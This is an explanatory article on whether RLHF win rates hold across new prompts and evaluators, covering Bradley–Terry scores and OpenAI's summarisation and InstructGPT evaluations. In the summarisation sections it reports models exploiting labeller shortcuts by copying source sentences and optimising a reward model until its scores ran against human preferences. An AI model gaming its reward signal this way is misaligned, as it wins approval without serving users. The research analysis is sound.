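# Do preference win rates of RLHF-trained models carry over to other prompts and other evaluators?

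## What a win rate measures and what it depends on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to give answers that people prefer. The usual evidence that the training worked is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which evaluators choose the trained model's answer over that of another model, its opponent. Every win rate is measured with particular prompts (the requests that the models answer), particular evaluators and a particular opponent. Someone who reads that a model wins 70% of the time will use it on different prompts and judge it by different tastes. Since 2020, researchers have been gathering evidence on whether a win rate still holds when the prompts and evaluators change.

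*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that later versions of RLHF build on. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 labellers to write example answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, to imitate those answers. This first stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, the labellers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, the team used an optimisation algorithm to adjust the fine-tuned model towards answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The team called the resulting models InstructGPT. Developers have since added a good deal to this recipe. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*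 describes recent recipes that train several specialist models and merge them into one, so a win rate for a current chatbot usually reflects much more than RLHF.

### From single choices to a percentage

A win rate is the share of prompts on which an evaluator prefers one model's answer to another's. To evaluate InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from customers whose requests they had kept out of the training data. They measured how often labellers preferred each model's answer to that of their largest SFT model, which they chose as a fixed baseline because its performance was near the middle of the models tested.

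Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena until January 2026), the best-known public user of such comparisons, has neither a fixed opponent nor a fixed list of prompts. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes before the site reveals their names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Analysts commonly count a tie as half a win for each model. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) does this and excludes "both bad" votes.

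Some labelling interfaces ask how strongly a person prefers one answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers reduce the reply to a binary choice when they train a reward model. The winning answer also need not be correct, since it only has to be better than the alternative shown.

To put the definition exactly, let p(x, j) be the probability that evaluator j, faced with the answers of model A and opponent B to prompt x, chooses A's. The win rate of A against B is the average of these probabilities:

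W(A, B; P, J) = E[ p(x, j) ], with x drawn from P and j drawn from J

A win rate is the average probability that an evaluator prefers the model's response to an opponent's, taken over a prompt distribution P (the mix of requests in the test) and an evaluator pool J. Changing P or J changes how those probabilities are weighted, and may bring in prompts or people that the old test never sampled. A different opponent changes the probabilities themselves. The error bars on a published win rate don't account for any of these changes, because they show only how much the win rate would vary if the researchers sampled again from the same P and J.

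A model's overall win rate depends on the mix of prompts, which varies between tests. In OpenAI's customer data, 45.6% of prompts asked the model to generate text, 11.2% asked it to brainstorm, and about 18% asked for classification or question answering. Academic test sets lean towards these last two tasks because a computer can mark them. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 0.6% of prompts on Arena are about SQL, a database language. If a model went from winning every SQL comparison to losing every one, its overall win rate would drop by only 0.6 of a percentage point, so a company that wants a model for database work would learn almost nothing from the overall figure.

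A win rate depends on the evaluators' instructions as well as their tastes. OpenAI's labellers had passed a screening test that partly measured their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the criterion for "better" changed within one project. The labellers had not written the prompts and had to guess what the customer wanted. Any two of them agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Arena's voters, by contrast, judge answers to their own questions and follow no rubric. This links the prompts (P) to the judges (J), because the people who ask about code also vote on the answers about code. An influx of new visitors therefore changes both the prompts and the tastes.

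A win rate depends on the opponent. In 85 ± 3% of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3. When the researchers added a carefully chosen prefix to GPT-3's prompts to get it to follow instructions, the same InstructGPT model's win rate fell to 71 ± 4%. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that the choice of opponent can also change the ranking of models when language models do the judging.

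### Why the win rate follows its dataset

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, proved that comparison data alone cannot supply a steadier measure than a win rate. They break such data into four parts: a distribution of prompts, two sources of answers, and the probability that evaluators prefer one given answer to another. Researchers choose the prompts and the sources of answers, but they cannot choose the preference probabilities directly, because the setting in which they collect the judgements determines them.

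Zhang and Ranganath then impose two conditions on any measure of a model. With one prompt and one answer from each side, *preference-consistency* requires the score to rise whenever evaluators become more likely to prefer the model's answer. *Prevalence-consistency* requires the score on a mixture of prompts to be the weighted average of the scores on its parts. If 30% of the prompts concern code and 70% letters, the score on the whole set must equal 30% of the score on code plus 70% of the score on letters. The same rule must hold for mixtures of the model's own answers and of the opponent's.

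The only measures that meet both conditions average h(p) over the prompts and over both models' answers, where p is the preference probability and h is some strictly increasing function. Setting h(p) = p gives the ordinary win rate. Other popular measures fail to meet both conditions. For example, researchers sometimes check whether a model ranks stored pairs of answers in the right order, but the pairs may contain answers that the model would hardly ever write, so the check gives those answers the wrong weight.

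This is a strong argument for reporting win rates, but not for expecting them to hold elsewhere, because the prevalences in the theorem come from one dataset. If code went from 30% of the prompts to 70%, a prevalence-consistent measure would have to change unless the model did equally well on code and letters. Prevalence-consistency makes the win rate the right summary of a dataset, but it also ties the win rate to that dataset's mix of prompts. The proof does not cover prompts or evaluators from outside the dataset.

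### Bradley–Terry scores

By January 2024 Arena had collected votes on more than 50 models, which makes over 1,200 possible pairs, each with its own win rate. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, condensed them with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It assigns each competitor one number, fitted so that the differences between numbers predict who wins. On the scale that Arena uses,

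Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A) / 400))

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Only the difference between them matters. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* accordingly treats the 1,000 points that the site adds to every score, to match the range of chess ratings, as purely cosmetic.

A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. The leading models are much closer than that. In the sample results in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the site's ranking software, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124 and OpenAI's o3 scores 1079. With that 45-point lead, Gemini's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−45/400)), so voters would prefer its answer in roughly 56 comparisons out of 100.

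The model also predicts win rates for pairs that nobody has compared, because odds multiply under its assumptions. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 78% of the time (odds of 1.5 times 2.33, or 3.5 to 1). Real preferences follow this rule only loosely. InstructGPT beat the SFT opponent 73.4% of the time, and that opponent beat a version of GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a compilation of academic language tasks, about 70% of the time. Multiplying the odds predicts that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model 87% of the time. When labellers compared the two directly, InstructGPT won 78% of the time, give or take 4 points.

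A score fitted this way depends on the prompts and voters behind it. Frick and colleagues consider the case where each prompt has its own Bradley–Terry scores. The win rate over a mix of prompts is then an average of the win rates on each prompt and in general no longer fits the formula, so the analyst has to fit new scores for each mix. Arena reweights votes so that scores do not depend on how often it pairs particular models, according to the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. The policy includes no such correction for what visitors ask or who they are.

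Averaging choices also discards how much better the winning answer was. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) points out that a model can have a higher average chance of winning than its opponent but lower average utility (how much the answers are worth to the user). For example, utility might be measured on a scale from 0 to 1. On four prompts in five, model A's answer is better by 0.2, and evaluators choose it 88% of the time. On the fifth, it is worse by 1, and they almost never choose it. These numbers fit a single Bradley–Terry curve. A's win rate is about 70%, but its answers are worth 0.04 less on average than the opponent's.

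### How a new mix reverses the order

Suppose model A wins 60% of comparisons with model B on easy prompts and 35% on hard ones. If 80% of the test prompts are easy, A's overall win rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 35% = 55%, and A looks like the better model. If only 20% are easy, A's overall win rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 35% = 40%, and B looks better, even though the models and the evaluators' opinions of each answer are the same.

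| Share of easy prompts | A's win rate against B | Equivalent gap on Arena's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | A leads by 35 points |
| 60% | 50% | level |
| 20% | 40% | B leads by 70 points |

The difference between the highest and lowest scores is about 105 points, while the 95% interval around Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in the *Arena-Rank* sample extends about 6.5 points either way. That interval reflects sampling error and doesn't indicate how much a different set of prompts could change the score.

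The order can flip here because A's win rates on easy and hard prompts lie on opposite sides of 50%. If A had won 60% of the easy comparisons and 52% of the hard ones, it would have led under every mix of the two, though by a varying margin. The overall win rate alone can't distinguish these cases, since it can be 55% both for a model that wins 55% on every kind of prompt and for one that wins 60% on most prompts and 35% on the rest. Frick and colleagues estimate such a split between two OpenAI models, with o1-mini beating GPT-4o on arithmetic and losing to it on writing a suspenseful horror story.

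If we know the win rate on each slice (a subset of prompts scored separately), we can calculate the overall win rate for any mix of those slices, assuming the rates within them don't change. We can't do this for kinds of prompts the test didn't include, such as questions in another language, because we have no measured win rate for them. Those prompts require a new comparison.

A win rate depends on the mix of evaluators in the same way. If one group prefers A 70% of the time and another prefers it 40% of the time, a panel split evenly between them gives A a 55% win rate. If the first group makes up only a quarter of the panel, A's win rate drops to 47.5% and it loses the comparison, even though the prompts and answers are the same.

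A win rate from human evaluators is also ambiguous. A rate of 60% for model A could mean that every evaluator picks A six times in ten, or that 60% of evaluators always pick A and the rest never do. In the first case, a new panel drawn from the same population would give about 60% regardless of who was on it. In the second, the result could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on who was chosen. One vote per person cannot distinguish these cases, and the Arena data of January 2024 held about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Aiyer and Shao propose having the same user judge the same pair of models on the same task repeatedly, which a public voting site does not ordinarily do.

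### Size, order and quality

"The win rate transfers" can be a claim about the size of the win rate, the ranking of the models, or the quality of the answers to the new prompts. People often confuse these claims, though evidence for one may not support another.

The size of a win rate carries over if a model that won 70% of comparisons in the original test wins about 70% in the new one. Forecasting how many users will prefer an upgrade requires this. It fails easily, because if win rates differ between kinds of prompts or groups of evaluators, the average moves when their shares change.

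A claim about which model wins is weaker than a claim about the size of its win rate. If A's win rate over B drops from 70% to 55%, the size has not carried over, but A is still ahead, and that may be all a buyer choosing between the two needs to know. Rankings of many models change more easily than the order of a single pair, because adjacent models near the top are often only a few points apart and a modest shift in win rates can swap them.

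A win rate cannot show whether a model does well on new prompts, because the better of two answers may still be bad. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the source, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. With an improvement of that size, a model can win a great many comparisons and still make something up in about one answer in five. On prompts that both models handle perfectly, the win rate moves towards 50% because evaluators have little reason to prefer either answer.

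Judging a model's quality requires a measure that does not depend on which model it is compared with. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rate each answer from 1 to 7 and mark whether it followed the instruction. Frick and colleagues brought Arena's "both bad" votes back into the statistics, so that a model's score reflects its absolute quality as well as its standing against rivals. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT could summarise code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, though both were rare in its training data. This was a claim about quality, based on trying such prompts and reading the answers.

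## OpenAI's early tests: news summaries, new labellers and other customers' prompts

Some of the earliest evidence on whether win rates transfer comes from three papers that OpenAI researchers wrote between 2019 and 2022. The models were versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the percentages do not describe any current chatbot, but later researchers have reused the test designs.

In the oldest of the three, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the choices of labellers from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and then had Scale's labellers judge the results. They called this kind of evaluation "perilous". A high win rate from the labellers whose choices trained a model shows only that the model has learned what they choose, which may not be what the researchers wanted. Training also rewards the model for exploiting any quirk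 in the way the labellers work.

### What the labellers of 2019 rewarded

Their summarisation results support the warning. Labellers read a Reddit post or a news article with four candidate summaries and picked the best. The team trained its main models on 60,000 of these choices. In the final evaluation, three labellers judged summaries of each text, for 1,024 texts from each source, using the same instructions as in training. The majority preferred the model's summary to a human-written one for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

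Ziegler and colleagues found these numbers worrying, and when they read the summaries they saw that the model had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source and judged 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones accurate. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the text to the trained model's summary, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

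The researchers did not share this preference. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the same work, they wrote that the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. They thought labellers wanted to work quickly, and that the quickest method was to check whether a summary copied from the source and select it if it did. The agreement rates loosely fit this account. When asked to pick the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers made the same choice 61% of the time, two labellers 46%, and a researcher and a labeller 38%. Guessing would give 25%. The 38% figure has a margin of error of 5 points, so the gap between it and 46% is only suggestive.

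The 96% would surely have been lower if the researchers had been the evaluators, but nobody can tell by how much. They regularly judged outputs during the project, but felt uneasy about reporting their own verdicts and published only the accuracy check.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a group that included several of the 2019 researchers, began by repairing the labelling. They sent out comparisons in large batches instead of collecting them while the model trained, put each labeller through paid training, answered questions in a chat room, and dismissed the weakest performers. In the evaluations behind their main win rates, labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. (With two summaries to choose from, guessing would give 50%.)

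The researchers closed the gap between the two groups of evaluators by teaching the labellers to judge as they did, so a win rate from these labellers should carry over to the researchers. The study did not test whether it also carries over to readers without that training.

The training posts came from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Labellers compared each model's summary with the one the poster had written. An RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) won 61% of these comparisons. A supervised model with ten times as many parameters, trained to imitate the posters' summaries, won 43%.

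The RLHF models won partly because they had learned to write longer summaries, which cover more of the post. Correcting for length lowered their win rate against the post authors' summaries by about 5 points, to about 65% for the larger model (6.7 billion parameters). Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size. Readers who value brevity more than these labellers did would presumably prefer its summaries less often, but the correction gives no reason to think they would favour the summaries it was compared with.

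The team then tested the Reddit-trained models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training. About two thirds of the Reddit posts had been about relationships. The Reddit-trained models wrote summaries about half as long as those of models trained on news, and the two ranges of length barely overlapped, so win rates would largely have measured whether labellers preferred short or long summaries. Stiennon and colleagues therefore asked labellers to rate each summary from 1 to 7.

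| Source of the news summary | Trained to summarise | Average length (characters) | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | – | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, a model from Google | News | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human-written reference | – | 314 | 5.54 |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion parameters | News | 300 | 5.40 |
| RLHF, 6.7 billion | Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| RLHF, 1.3 billion | Reddit | 166 | 4.86 |
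| No summarisation training, 6.7 billion | – | 142 | 4.60 |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |

The models ranked in the same order on news as on Reddit. The larger RLHF model scored 0.84 points more than the supervised Reddit model of the same size, and even the small RLHF model beat that supervised model. The larger RLHF model also came within 0.15 points of a model trained on news summaries. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with GPT-4 as the judge and also found a near-tie (win rates of 8.5% and 10.5%).

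Imitating Reddit summaries, by contrast, does not seem to have helped with news for models of this size. The model with no summarisation training, which had some example news summaries in its prompt, scored slightly higher than the supervised Reddit model. The RLHF model started as that supervised model, so its advantage on news must have come from the human feedback stage.

Part of the 0.84-point gap again reflects length. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that an extra 100 characters went with 0.38 more points for the supervised model's summaries and 0.87 more for the RLHF model's. The RLHF summaries were 48 characters longer, which would account for 0.18 to 0.42 points, or roughly a fifth to a half of the gap. They also took these slopes to suggest that the RLHF model would do better still if it wrote more. Applying this to summaries as long as a typical news summary means extrapolating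 far beyond the data. The model's summaries averaged 175 characters with a standard deviation of 30, so one of 300 characters would be about four standard deviations above the average.

The Reddit-trained models were also at a disadvantage because they could read only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of an article, while the supervised news model could read 1,999.

Labellers rated the first three sentences of the article well above the human reference, so the abstract's claim that the summaries were "nearly as good as the human reference" is weaker than it sounds. In 2019 much the same researchers had seen this pattern and blamed the labellers. This time they read a sample of 143 judgements and mostly agreed with the labellers. In 20 of these, labellers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key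 point and 10 added information that was not in the article. The references were highlights from the news sites, often written as if the reader had already seen the headline.

OpenAI also changed the rubric slightly for news summaries. It told labellers to give less weight to flowing sentences, because the highlights had begun as bullet points, and less to matching the purpose of the original text. The ratings therefore test the new prompts and the new rubric together, again with evaluators trained by OpenAI.

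### The reward model on news

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward model, which was trained only on Reddit comparisons, on news. This matters for transfer because RLHF teaches a model only the preferences that the reward model has learned. They took pairs of news summaries written by one supervised model and measured how often the reward model gave the higher score to the summary a labeller preferred. They did the same with pairs of Reddit summaries.

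| How often each agreed with a labeller | Reddit pairs | News pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7% | 66.5% |
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Always choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 62.4% |

On news summaries, the reward model agreed with labellers 66.5 ± 1.3% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 66.9 ± 4.3% of the time. By this measure, the model did about as well as a person, though it had never trained on news. Its agreement with labellers was 3 points lower on news than on Reddit, and agreement among labellers was about 4 points lower. The news pairs may have been harder to tell apart, because the team sampled them with a setting that makes a model's outputs more alike.

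The result is less impressive when compared with the rule in the last row of the table, which always picks the longer summary. That rule matched labellers 62.4% of the time on news, so the reward model's lead over it shrank from about 13 points to 4. The researchers had found elsewhere that the reward model was biased towards longer summaries, and it picked the longer one in 64.7% of the news pairs. Some of its success on news may therefore come from this bias happening to match labellers' choices.

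Matching one labeller is also a fairly low standard, because the combined vote of several labellers predicted another labeller's choice on news 74.5% of the time, though with a margin of error of nearly 7 points.

The reward model was less reliable on summaries from models that had been trained hard against it. Using an earlier version, the team trained a series of models to optimise its score increasingly hard. Labellers liked the summaries better at first and then worse, but the win rate that the reward model predicted stayed high. By the end, its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. A reward model can thus work on a new subject and still fail on a new style of answer, including one that training against it has produced.

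Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues later rebuilt the Reddit experiment in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), using Pythia, an openly available family of models, and GPT-3.5 in place of human judges. Win rates against the human-written summaries again rose with model size. The posts came from the same dataset, so this supports transfer to other models and another evaluator but doesn't test transfer to other prompts. They also noticed that OpenAI's validation data covers 241 different pairings of summary sources, against 47 in the training data. A reward model's accuracy on the validation data therefore partly measures how well it handles unfamiliar sources.

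### Prompts from other customers

With InstructGPT, OpenAI moved from summaries to almost any task its customers requested. Ouyang and colleagues tested the model on prompts from customers who had none in the training data. A random split would have made the test easier, because a developer may send the same template hundreds of times with different text pasted in, and some copies would have ended up in training and others in the test. The team also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and took no more than about 200 from any one customer.

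The resulting test set held 3,196 prompts from nearly 1,800 customers. These prompts gave the win rates already reported, 85% against plain GPT-3 and 71% against GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt (a prefix containing examples of the behaviour wanted). Labellers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

To choose the few-shot prefix, two of the researchers each spent an hour trying out candidates, and the team kept the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score. That couple of hours' work on the opponent's prompt lowered the win rate by 14 points. Nothing in the new-customer test changed the win rate by a comparable amount.

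The new customers had a lot in common with the old ones. All of them had typed their prompts into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, and the team used no data from finished products. For most of the project, customers came off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this biased the group towards the company's own networks. Over 96% of the data was in English. A split by customer is therefore good evidence about other customers from the same list, but much weaker evidence about a hospital, a school or a Portuguese speaker, because few such users, if any, were on it.

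The win rate excludes some prompts. Labellers skipped requests whose purpose was very unclear, and OpenAI generally told them to skip those they lacked the expertise to judge. The remaining prompts are therefore skewed towards requests that a generalist can understand and assess.

Customers in the main test had written their prompts for models that follow instructions, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself, a slightly harder test of the result. Many of these prompts give no instruction. One example is "The name of the next Star Wars movie is", which the model has to continue.

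The results did not change significantly, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This is the most persuasive of the paper's prompt tests, because the models ranked in the same order even though the new prompts favoured the opponent. The team compared the models indirectly, through each one's win rate against the SFT model, so there is no figure comparable to the 85% for these prompts.

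### Labellers who had not trained the model

Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data. Like the first group, they came from Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, but they had not taken the screening test. The new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did.

This partly answers the 2019 warning, since InstructGPT had not merely learned the habits of the people who trained it. But the copying problem in 2019 came from a shortcut that many labellers seem to have taken to get through paid work quickly. A second group from the same suppliers, paid for the same kind of task, could easily share such a habit, and its votes would then confirm the first group's mistake. Ouyang and colleagues called this an initial study and wanted more work on broader groups of users.

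Members of the new group agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the training labellers, so the lack of screening did not make the new group less consistent. But neither figure measures agreement between the two groups, which could each be consistent and still prefer different answers.

A further experiment came closer to measuring that. The team split the training labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6 ± 0.9%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models' advantage over chance was 22.4 points with familiar labellers and 19.6 points, about seven eighths as large, with new ones.

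The drop is small but larger than the error margins, so the reward models had learned something specific to individual labellers. All five groups had passed the same screening, so the experiment tested transfer within one team. It also tested only the reward models, and did not measure how a 3-point loss in accuracy would affect the win rate of a model trained against one.

That team was small, with roughly 40 labellers, and in some ways unusual. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, most were under 35, and none was over 64. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and settled their hard cases in a shared chat room. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because labellers were instructed to reward humility about what one knows. New labellers following the same instructions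 would probably reward the same hedging.

Both groups of labellers also had to guess what the customers wanted, and the customers did not judge the outputs themselves. An ambiguous request may well mislead different labellers in the same way, so agreement between the two groups is little evidence that the customers would have agreed with either.

### Academic tasks

Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of academic tasks, FLAN and T0, and tested the resulting models on the same customers' prompts. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. The team suggested that this was because the academic collections lean towards tasks that customers seldom need, and because their inputs are less varied than real requests.

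Both explanations involve a mismatch between training prompts and test prompts, so the result is evidence that learning to follow one mix of instructions may carry over poorly to another. It is less useful as a measure of how good RLHF is, because InstructGPT had trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts and on the preferences of the people who judged it. The other two models had neither advantage, though the team helped them a little by using its reward model to choose which version of each to test.

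InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3 on customers' prompts but scored below it on some academic tests. Before the team adjusted its method, RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP and a test of French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary text back into the training reversed most of the declines, but the final InstructGPT model still trailed GPT-3 on those three. These tests used different prompts and also replaced the labellers with automatic scoring, so the lower scores could be due to either change or both.

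The instructions in a prompt could also change the result of a comparison. When asked to continue a text respectfully, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that request the difference disappeared, and when asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. This is to be expected of a model trained to follow instructions, but it means that whether InstructGPT is less toxic depends on what users ask for.

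### How large a shift the results could survive

The order of the models held up with new customers and new labellers partly because the gaps between the models were so large. If unfamiliar prompts replaced half of the InstructGPT test and the win rate on the other half stayed at 85%, InstructGPT would have to win fewer than 15% of the comparisons on the new prompts to lose its overall lead. Against GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, the threshold would be 29%. Neither prompts from customers on the same waiting list nor labellers from the same suppliers were likely to cause a swing that large.

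Gaps like these arise when only one of the two models has had RLHF. Most comparisons today are between models that have both had it, and the gaps are smaller. For example, Arena's sample scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro beats o3 56% of the time. If unfamiliar prompts replaced half of that test, o3 would move ahead once Gemini's win rate on them fell below 44%. A 12-point drop would not have changed which model came first in any of OpenAI's early tests against GPT-3.

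## RLHF and supervised fine-tuning on harder instructions

OpenAI tested its models on unfamiliar prompts mainly to confirm that they had improved. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) examined which stage of training helps a model with such prompts. It compared models trained only with SFT to models that also went through RLHF, both on prompts like those in the training data and on unfamiliar ones.

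Their main models all started from LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. The team followed OpenAI's recipe, including its reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The RLHF models had all the training of the SFT models plus an extra stage, so the study measures the effect of that stage and doesn't compare two methods given the same data.

Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers to a prompt and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. If best-of-16 does as well as RLHF on new prompts, RLHF's benefit there probably comes from the reward model rather than the reinforcement learning.

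The models did two tasks. For summarisation, the team trained its own models on OpenAI's Reddit data and tested them on Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, it used models from AlpacaFarm, a research framework released in 2023. AlpacaFarm's SFT model had learned to imitate text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and its reward model had learned from human comparisons of the SFT model's answers.

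GPT-4 acted as the judge and chose between each model's answer and a reference answer. People had written the reference summaries, and text-davinci-003 had written the reference answers to instructions. The main measure of transfer was

generalisation gap = win rate on familiar prompts − win rate on unfamiliar prompts

A smaller gap means that the model lost less when the prompts changed.

### Three sets of instructions

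The AlpacaFarm training prompts came from Self-Instruct, a procedure that uses a language model to generate new instructions similar to a few examples. Kirk and colleagues ran Self-Instruct again and used the new prompts as their familiar set. Their first unfamiliar set was AlpacaEval, 805 prompts that other researchers gathered from several public collections of instructions and dialogues.

The second unfamiliar set, Sequential Instructions, was created for the study using a modified Self-Instruct procedure, in which text-davinci-003 wrote instructions with several related steps. One instruction asks the model to summarise the history of the Cold War, explain the outcome and discuss its significance for the world today. A good answer has to complete every step.

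Sequential Instructions are harder than the training prompts, but they aren't about different subjects. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, reused all three sets and measured how similar each was in content to the SFT training prompts, using averaged sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). AlpacaEval scored 0.08, the familiar set 0.13 and Sequential Instructions 0.15. By this measure the "furthest" set was the closest to the training data, which makes sense because a version of the same procedure produced it. A good result on Sequential Instructions is therefore evidence of transfer to more demanding requests, but only weak evidence of transfer to unfamiliar subjects.

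### Checking GPT-4 against people

Kirk and colleagues checked how well their judge, GPT-4, agreed with people on summaries. They first gave it pairs of summaries that OpenAI's labellers had already compared. It agreed with the labellers on 71.7% of Reddit pairs and 65.5% of news pairs, about as often as the labellers agreed with each other. None of those summaries came from the models being studied, so the team also had people compare those models' summaries with the reference summaries for a sample of 25 texts from each source. Two people judged each comparison.

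| Judge | Model | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | RLHF | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| GPT-4 | SFT | 40% | 8% | 32 |
| People | RLHF | 48% | 30% | 18 |
| People | SFT | 40% | 30% | 10 |

On this sample, the SFT model's gap was twice the RLHF model's when GPT-4 made the choices, but only about half the RLHF model's when people did. With only 25 texts per source, each gap has a margin of error of 20 points or more, so both results are weak evidence. Still, the check does not show that GPT-4 would measure the gaps as people do.

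Kirk and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4 and the human judges made the same choice 69–74% of the time. On news, a judge that always chose the reference would have matched people nearly as often, because they preferred the reference to each model's summaries 70% of the time. GPT-4 matched them 72% of the time for the SFT model and 74% for the RLHF model. Its advantage was larger on Reddit, where it matched people 72% of the time for the SFT model and 69% for the RLHF model, compared with 60% and 52% for always choosing the reference.

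The team did not run its own human check on the instruction-following task, which produced its most important result. It relied on the tests that AlpacaEval's developers had run on their GPT-4 judge.

### What changed on unfamiliar prompts

On Reddit summaries, best-of-16 had the highest win rate against the references, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three did worse on news, but their order stayed the same and the gaps between them were similar. Kirk and colleagues concluded that no method had a particular advantage in generalisation here.

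The reward model had probably lost little accuracy on news. It matched the choices of OpenAI's labellers on 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs, and the labellers agreed with each other less often on news. Best-of-16's win rate fell by the same amount as SFT's, so Kirk and colleagues attributed the whole fall to the SFT model that wrote the candidates. If all 16 summaries are poor, even a reliable reward model can only pick the best of them.

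In Kirk and colleagues' instruction-following experiments, RLHF had the highest win rate on all three test sets, followed by best-of-16 and then SFT. The generalization gaps were about equal on AlpacaEval, but RLHF had a much smaller gap than SFT on Sequential Instructions, which is the paper's main evidence that RLHF transfers better. The paper plots these win rates as bars without printing the values.

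When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the models' answers directly, the RLHF model's win rate against the SFT model was about 3.5 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar prompts. The win rate of best-of-16 against SFT rose by about the same amount. They took this as a sign that both methods generalise better than SFT, even where the gaps show no difference. The evidence is weak, because the familiar set they released has 1,033 prompts and AlpacaEval has 805, so sampling error alone could move the difference by about 4 points either way. The two rises also aren't independent evidence, because both comparisons use the same SFT answers.

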